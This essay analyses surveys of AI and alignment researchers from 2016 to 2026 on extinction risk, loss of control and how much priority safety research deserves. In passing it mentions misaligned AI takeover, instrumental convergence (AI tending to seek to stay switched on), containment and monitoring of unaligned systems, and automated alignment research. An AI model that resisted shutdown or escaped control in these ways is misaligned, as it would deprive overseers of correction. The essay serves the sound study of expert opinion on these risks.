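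The change between the two years is probably real. AI Impacts gives no count for these questions in 2022, but 536 people finished that survey and 263 of them answered the separate question on priority, so about 270 were left for the questions on Russell's passage. The ten-point fall in the "less valuable" share is about three times the sampling error for groups of that size. The wider pool of venues doesn't seem to explain the fall either, since Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same opinions as the full sample.

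These answers are rankings and can't be turned into probabilities. One person might call the problem very important because they see a 1% chance of extinction, another because they see a 60% chance of expensive accidents. The respondents had also just read a well-known computer scientist's argument with no reply to it, so some may have been agreeing that the passage was good.

### Important, but not more valuable today

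Respondents who call a problem very important but don't rank work on it above other work may be consistent, because the two questions use different scales. Importance is rated on an absolute scale, so a respondent can rate a dozen problems "very important". Value today is rated relative to everything else in AI, including the respondent's own chosen work. Someone who thinks the field has many very important problems should therefore answer "as valuable".

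The published shares don't pair each person's two answers, but they do limit how many people can have thought the problem important and work on it less valuable than other work. In 2023, 86% thought the problem at least moderately important and 30% thought work on it less valuable than other work, so between 16% and 30% of respondents must have held both views. For 2022 the range is 22% to 40%. If only answers of "very important" or higher count, the overlap could be zero in both years, because the two groups add up to less than 100% (54% + 30% in 2023 and 58% + 40% in 2022). An overlap of zero is very unlikely, but the published shares alone don't rule it out.

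One reason respondents might think the work less valuable is that it can wait. On this view, a problem with highly advanced AI becomes urgent only when such AI is near, and researchers will know far more about these systems by then. Grace and colleagues seem to read the item this way, because their summary of changes since 2016 says that respondents now rated the problem more "urgent", a word that does not appear in the question. Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys give this reading some support. The combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share of respondents who thought the work less valuable fell from 40% to 30%. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and could have moved both answers separately. AI Impacts has released the anonymised data, so somebody could check whether the people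 who expect advanced AI soonest also value the work most.

Another possible reason is that no good approach exists yet. A doctor in 1850 might have considered cancer a dreadful disease and still thought that building sewers would save more lives. This explanation is consistent with 57% of respondents thinking the problem was harder than others. But someone who expects the problem to be both hard and distant also has a reason to start early, because solving it may take decades. The answers about difficulty alone can't show which way a respondent reasoned.

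The 2023 survey gives a little evidence on how far respondents expected interpretability research to get. Of 912 people, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to know its true reasons for a choice. For 2043, the median respondent gave about even odds that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The 2043 question is easier to satisfy because it requires only some systems, so the answers suggest slow progress at best. They fit the view that interpretability lacks a good method now, but they don't show how much research respondents assumed would happen in those 20 years.

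Or respondents might think enough people already work on the problem that one more researcher would add little. This is hard to reconcile with the answers on priority, since only 22% thought society's present effort was about right.

### How much priority safety research should get

The priority question apparently went to the half of the sample that was not asked about Russell's argument. The 1,322 people who judged the argument and the 1,329 who answered on priority add up to almost exactly the 2,650 who finished the 2023 survey. It is therefore unlikely that many people answered both questions, so nobody can test how the two opinions are related within individuals.

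The loose definition of safety research that AI Impacts used also leaves out any reduction in risk that comes only from making systems more capable. For example, work that improves a driving system's vision doesn't count, even if it leads to fewer crashes. The examples of safety research were work on making systems easier for people to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Respondents then said how much society should prioritise this work "relative to how much it is currently prioritized".

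| Answer | 2016 (167 people) | 2022 (263) | 2023 (1,329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

The share who wanted more or much more rose from 49% in 2016 to roughly 70% in 2022, and the difference between 2022 and 2023 is well within sampling error. The share answering "much more" more than doubled, while the share answering "more" hardly changed. Presumably many people moved up one step, with those entering "more" replacing those who left it, and few went straight from "about the same" to "much more".

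A respondent who answered "more" wanted more safety research than society was doing in the year of the survey, so the baseline changed between 2016 and 2022. The amount of safety research surely grew in between, which means opinion shifted further than the table suggests. Respondents did not have to know the current amount or name a better one. Someone who thinks safety should rise from 1% to 2% of AI research can answer "much more", and so can someone who thinks it should rise to half.

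This also explains how 70% of one half of the sample could want safety research prioritized more when only 31% of the other half thought alignment work more valuable than other work. The first group compared the priority safety research should have with its current priority, and the second compared alignment work with the rest of the field. A researcher who thinks that safety gets far too little attention and that most people should keep working on other things would be in the 70% but not the 31%.

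The subject was also much wider. The priority question covers policy research, which the 2021 survey left out, as well as technical work. In 2023, half the respondents saw an added example about bias, but it made no detectable difference to the answers (the two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations). Respondents may ignore examples, or many of them may already have been thinking of problems like bias.

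Other answers from 2023 make the second explanation plausible. Of the 1,345 people who rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme concern". Of the 671 people asked, 55% thought that concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of those who want more safety research must therefore want it for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

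### Loss of control

AI Impacts asked each respondent for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, using one of three versions of the question. In one version the cause is AI advances in general, in another it is human inability to control AI, and the third adds a 100-year limit to the first. AI Impacts also asked all respondents to assume that someone will eventually build AI that outperforms people at every task, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

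| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The two rows are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity and so can't be likelier than all of them together. The 2022 survey had the same problem, with a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. AI Impacts said at the time that this could have been noise, since different people had answered the two questions, in groups of only about 150. It could also have been the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a specific story more probable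 than a vague one because it fits a familiar picture. The mismatch between the 2020 and 2021 surveys of risk researchers went in the same direction.

The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to give round answers such as 5% and 10%, so a median usually lands on one of those and jumps from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of people asked the general question answered at least 10%, and the median was 5%. For the control question, 51% did, and the median was 10%. The medians therefore differed by a factor of two when the share answering at least 10% differed by only four percentage points. If the wording made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The 2022 result makes chance a little less likely as the explanation, and the wording probably had some effect, but a modest one.

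The control question can't show what share of the total risk comes from loss of control, because dividing its mean by the general question's mean gives 120%. A safer conclusion is that most people probably had something like loss of control in mind when they answered the general question, since naming it did not lower their estimates.

The last row of the table is also odd. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and much else, and the question assumes that very capable AI arrives, so one would expect higher figures than in the first row. But the mean is about seven points lower, and the respondents were largely the same people. Perhaps they left more probability for good outcomes when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they answered a single question about extinction. Some may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad".

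None of the four rows directly concerns research, since even the control question leaves open why control would fail. That question is closest to Question 2 in Bensinger's survey, but the two differ in some cases. For example, a company might deliberately release a system that nobody can switch off, and the system might then do what the company had hoped. Machine-learning authors gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10% for loss of control, at most about half the roughly 40% and 30% that people who study the danger professionally gave for Question 2.

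### The criticism and the reply

Critics of the survey often start with its response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and heard from 15% of them, compared with 17% in 2022. In the FAQ, Grace answers that this is normal. She cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% could be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025 and about 50% larger, had a response rate of 4%.

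Even a normal response rate can bias the results if the 85% who stayed away think differently, and AI Impacts did more than most to address this. It paid each participant $50, after a trial in which a paid group of about 1,000 people responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. It sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the participants who saw a question answered it. About 490 people, roughly 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction.

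Grace and colleagues also looked up public details for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. These big differences in who took part matter only if the groups disagree, and mostly they don't. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Of authors with 1,000 citations or more, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field.

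People's opinions could still have affected whether they took part. Grace thinks AI safety specialists are probably more likely to answer, but that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median risk estimate was still 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought.

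This is a good defence of the 5%, but the FAQ doesn't apply it to the questions on research. As a rough check, suppose all of the 10.3% were enthusiasts who should not have been in the sample, and all wanted more priority for safety research. Without them, the share who want more would fall from 70% to about 67%. The result on Russell's problem is more sensitive to their removal. If the same people all called alignment work more valuable than other work, removing them would leave 23% who thought it more valuable and 33% who thought it less valuable, so the even balance of 2023 would shift back towards the pattern of 2022.

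Some people also refuse on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons. Twelve used it, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace guesses that such people might make up at most 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them opposed more safety research, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, about 64% of those invited would favour it.

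*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general extinction question to a self-selected audience, people attending a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% median among the machine-learning authors surveyed by AI Impacts. Self-selection is only part of the difference, because the event's organisers also offered ranges instead of an empty box, added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked it more than two years later. But if people already worried about AI had been heavily overrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, its median would presumably not have stayed at 5% in every round since 2016.

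Other critics think the questions are too speculative for anyone to answer. AI Impacts partly conceded this in the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire, where it warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked for best guesses. Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even poor guesses are enough to refute that. Second, policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and the guesses of a few thousand informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding. These reasons justify taking the worry seriously, but Grace accepts that they don't make 5% or 10% a reliable number. The objection is much weaker against the question on priority, which is about what society should do now and requires no forecast.

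The objection about framing effects has better evidence, most of it from AI Impacts. The survey asks for the date of human-level AI in two ways. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away. Asking about "all occupations" instead of "every task" moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues say that such large effects count against treating any one answer as accurate. They tried only one variation of the priority question, the extra example about bias. A stronger test would tell half the respondents how much safety research there is now, or ask what society should do less of to pay for more.

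Grace also replies to the worry, raised by the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with "1 in X" answers, that people who say 5% mean something far smaller. She argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. And if 5% really means less than 1%, it is hard to know what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or higher figures, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought little. This last point is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried probably think about the subject more.

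Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and some critics suspect that AI Impacts wanted results that would please them. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents, which would be a strange way to introduce bias. Outsiders can check the data but not the motives, and the questions have barely changed since 2016.

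According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%, since some respondents wrote in other risks and researchers often say that other things worry them more. Someone picturing a permanent dictatorship might want quite different research from someone picturing extinction.

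The answers are also three years old. In 2023, 35% of the 675 people who got the question said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two questions differ, and the respondents may too, but it would be surprising if opinion on safety research had not changed since 2023.

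## Surveys since 2024 on whether research is on track and where effort should go

Few survey organisers have asked researchers directly whether safety research will be enough. The technology company AE Studio did in 2024, asking roughly 125 alignment researchers how much they agreed that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. The most common answer, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", was "somewhat disagree". The company says that fewer than one in ten believed current methods would solve the core problem in time.

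The item comes closest to the first row of Anna and Ben's table, the chance that research falls short. Ben put that chance at 10% and would agree that research is on track. Anna put it at 50% and would probably choose the middle answer. Most of AE Studio's respondents disagreed, so they were more pessimistic about research than Anna, but the item doesn't cover what would happen if research failed. Someone might expect alignment to remain unsolved and still think the danger is small, for example because developers could monitor and contain systems that aren't fully aligned. An AE Studio post, *there should be more alignment driven startups*, infers from the result that humanity may well be on course to lose control of its future, without addressing this possibility.

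Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, also report that most of these respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so a belief that time had nearly run out can't explain their doubts. Respondents also doubted that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches, but they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. The typical respondent seems to have expected years of useful work that would leave the problem unsolved. These answers give much more detail about expected research paths than Bensinger's data do, though they still don't show how much additional research would have been enough.

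More than 60% of the sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Since fewer than 10% thought research was on track, at least half of the respondents must have wanted a slowdown without thinking research was on track. This would make sense for people who think the research needs more time and that money alone won't provide it, although some may have had other reasons for wanting a pause.

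AE Studio specialises in what it calls neglected approaches, and it treats the result as a reason to fund more of them. But respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theoretical work, where the company thinks most neglected approaches would fall. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour work with quick, measurable and prestigious results. That may be true, but researchers could also think that the existing theoretical approaches are poor, and that the field has gaps because nobody yet has a good idea for filling them.

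The sample has obvious weaknesses. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on online forums, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each one who had current funding for alignment research. It donated $3,720, which covers 93 people, so roughly a quarter of the sample apparently didn't qualify. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. When a LessWrong commenter guessed that the respondents were fairly junior, the company pointed out that they included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and that about three quarters had worked on alignment for more than a year. Berg and colleagues also found that stricter inclusion rules did not significantly change the main results. Still, AE Studio's website now calls these people "top alignment researchers", which overstates their standing.

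### Researchers who have become more hopeful

AE Studio's figures date from 2024, and some researchers have since become much more optimistic. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes one, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who would presumably now agree that research is on track. He left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because models improve gradually and no single new one will give its owner a decisive advantage. On this view, more research of at least one kind would now add almost nothing.

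David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gave a figure that few surveys collect. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. It therefore resembles an answer to the question that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did not ask in 2020, about the risk if nobody did any more safety research. It also limits what he could consistently answer to Question 1. If more research never does harm, his ordinary estimate must be 8% or lower, and too little research can't account for more than the whole of it. (He was estimating extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would come on top.)

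Even this is a little unclear, because Dalrymple is also hopeful about methods that use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Developers would have to adapt those methods to each new generation of models, and people might disagree about whether that is routine engineering or progress on alignment.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. He thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try. His scenario includes international coordination as well as more research, while Bensinger's imaginary civilisation adds only research. Subtracting 7% from Greenblatt's estimate for the world as it is would therefore overstate his answer to Question 1, unless he thought the coordination would not reduce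 the risk.

Others in the article doubted that progress so far would carry over to stronger systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. Stuart Russell thought safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation. Leike's concern falls under Question 1 because it is about research that hasn't been done. Russell's falls there only to the extent that more research would make safety cheap enough for companies to choose it without regulation.

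### Where leaders in the field would put more resources

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees before the meeting. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

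These figures look close to the 2021 answers to Question 1 (median 20%, mean 30%), but the two questions are very different. The Summit question had a deadline, covered every cause and did not mention AI. One respondent was mostly thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Like AE Studio, the organisers did not repeat Question 1.

They asked instead whether the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin". The scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The danger that people use AI to seize permanent power had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more spent on it. Efforts to improve the future of a civilisation that survives averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, so the respondents, many of whom have spent years warning about misalignment,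 leaned slightly towards spending less on it.

Almost all of that lean came from people who expect AGI after 2032. Those who expect it sooner leaned towards spending more. This would fit if people who expect AGI later think misalignment research can wait, or that others will pay for it by the time it's needed.

The organisers also asked which of 14 fields should get significantly more resources, and each person could choose up to three. People most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%). If everyone had chosen three fields at random, each field would have got about 12 votes.

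The organisers were asking how one community should spend its money, and that community already supports a lot of technical research, so the answers don't necessarily mean that respondents thought such research unimportant. AI companies also pay for technical research, but few of them are likely to fund campaigns for stricter regulation. One respondent wrote that all the causes deserved much more support and that the answers mainly showed which were most neglected. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it, and the same reasoning could apply to technical research that companies will do anyway. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research were answering about society as a whole. Someone could want society to do far more of this research and still advise a charity to spend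 its next million on policy.

A person could also rank technical research low and still give a high answer to Question 1. The hypothetical respondent who finds the problem extremely hard expects little from ten times as much research but a great deal from the full effort. No charity can fund the full effort, so this person might well vote for diplomacy. The organisers report that attendees broadly agreed that lack of talent was holding the field back more than lack of money, which would be another reason not to move funds towards research.

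A forum commenter found the item on dangers confusing and guessed that some attendees had wanted everything to grow and marked every danger "more", while others had assumed a fixed budget and marked some dangers down to make room for the rest. Attendees who thought misaligned AI was important would have had a reason to score it negatively only if they assumed a fixed budget. If so, the published averages mix the two groups, and a score of −0.14 could come from quite a few people who would support expanding misalignment work.

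Selection bias is a more serious objection to the risk estimates, as it was for the 2021 survey. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who were already worried. One commenter added that people who expect AGI to be very far off are also less likely to attend, and that those who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general think.

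The commenter who found the item confusing also objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one set of ideas, and had given them reading that argued for work on human takeover. The commenter thought these ideas made up maybe 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. An attendee thought about half of the supposedly missing schools of thought had been decently represented. The reading could have raised the score for human takeover, but the choice of attendees is less likely to explain the low ranking of technical research, since picking people for their worry about AI should, if anything, have raised it.

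### Researchers outside the safety field

For a survey published in 2025, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference. He got 111 responses (about 10%), and 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The respondents fell into two camps, which Field describes as seeing AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp would naturally give a low answer to Question 1, since people can redesign a tool that misbehaves. The second camp could go either way. Someone who thinks no amount of research will make such an agent controllable would also give a low answer, while someone who thinks it could be made controllable but that hardly anyone is working on it would give a high one.

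A researcher who has never read a paper on the subject can also agree that one should be concerned, whether because of a 1% risk or because concern is the responsible attitude. Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes that as a reason to explain the ideas better, which could work, though people who are already worried are more likely to go looking for them. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey read Russell's explanation of instrumental convergence just before they called the alignment problem important, and many of them may have been meeting the idea for the first time.

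A much larger survey appears to have found the opposite. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and about 3% named existential risk. This is the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues whose 4% response rate Grace cited when she defended her own survey.

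The 3% is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and near-certain harm from disinformation could sensibly name disinformation. Because the question was open and suggested no answers, the 3% shows how rarely existential risk is the first thing on researchers' minds. It doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss the risk, and Responsible AI UK goes too far when it summarises the result as researchers not being concerned. The London team itself says the answers are valuable as evidence of researchers' present perceptions, not as predictions.

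Like the AI Impacts answers, the 3% suggests that many researchers who want more safety research may have something other than extinction in mind.

In the survey that Sandle reported, the majority who favored slowing or stopping frontier AI was similar in size to the share of alignment researchers who supported a pause in 2024. Support for a slowdown bears on research only indirectly, because people may want one to protect jobs or give governments time to write laws, as well as to let safety researchers catch up.

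*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research could make systems advance faster than people can understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research. Because the statement collected only supporters' signatures, the total doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree. It does show that many people close to the work think that time for oversight and security may run short, and that a slowdown would itself require technical research.

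### Safety research done by AI systems

Bensinger wrote Question 1 in 2021, when "humanity not doing enough" research could only mean people not doing enough. AI systems now do some of the work. His notes in *Existential risk from AI survey results* don't seem to exclude them, since his example of a huge effort relies on emulated minds. People would also be building, paying for and directing the AI researchers. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether AI systems are included, because Question 1 compares two futures. If ours turns out drastically worse than that of the large-effort world, the loss counts regardless of who did the inadequate research. Suppose AI systems produce a lot of weak safety work, developers rely on it, and catastrophe follows. If two centuries of good work by ten thousand top researchers would have prevented the catastrophe, humanity did too little research.

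AI labour could supply the hours of research in the large-effort world fairly quickly. A hundred thousand copies of a system, each working round the clock at a human researcher's pace, would do two million researcher-years of work in about four and a half years. But Bensinger asked for good-quality work, which hours measure poorly. The hard part of safety research is often noticing a failure and finding a way to measure it.

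AI systems may also be worse at judging which work is worth doing than at carrying it out. If so, people will still have to pick the projects and recognise the good results, and their judgement will limit the value of the extra hours. Two million researcher-years could then go mostly to problems whose results are easy to score.

The timing in Bensinger's scenario is also wrong, because the researchers finish well before AGI and nothing else changes. Real AI systems will be able to do this research only as AGI approaches, and developers can use the same systems to build more powerful AI, so safety research speeds up alongside the danger it is meant to reduce. Attendees at the 2026 Summit disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a viable strategy, and some doubted that it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Two years earlier, AE Studio's respondents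 were fairly unenthusiastic about approaches that rely on AI to solve the problem. A respondent who shares those doubts might not change their answer to Question 1 even if AI systems took over most safety research, while one who trusts the systems might cut theirs from 30% to 5% without thinking AGI any less dangerous.
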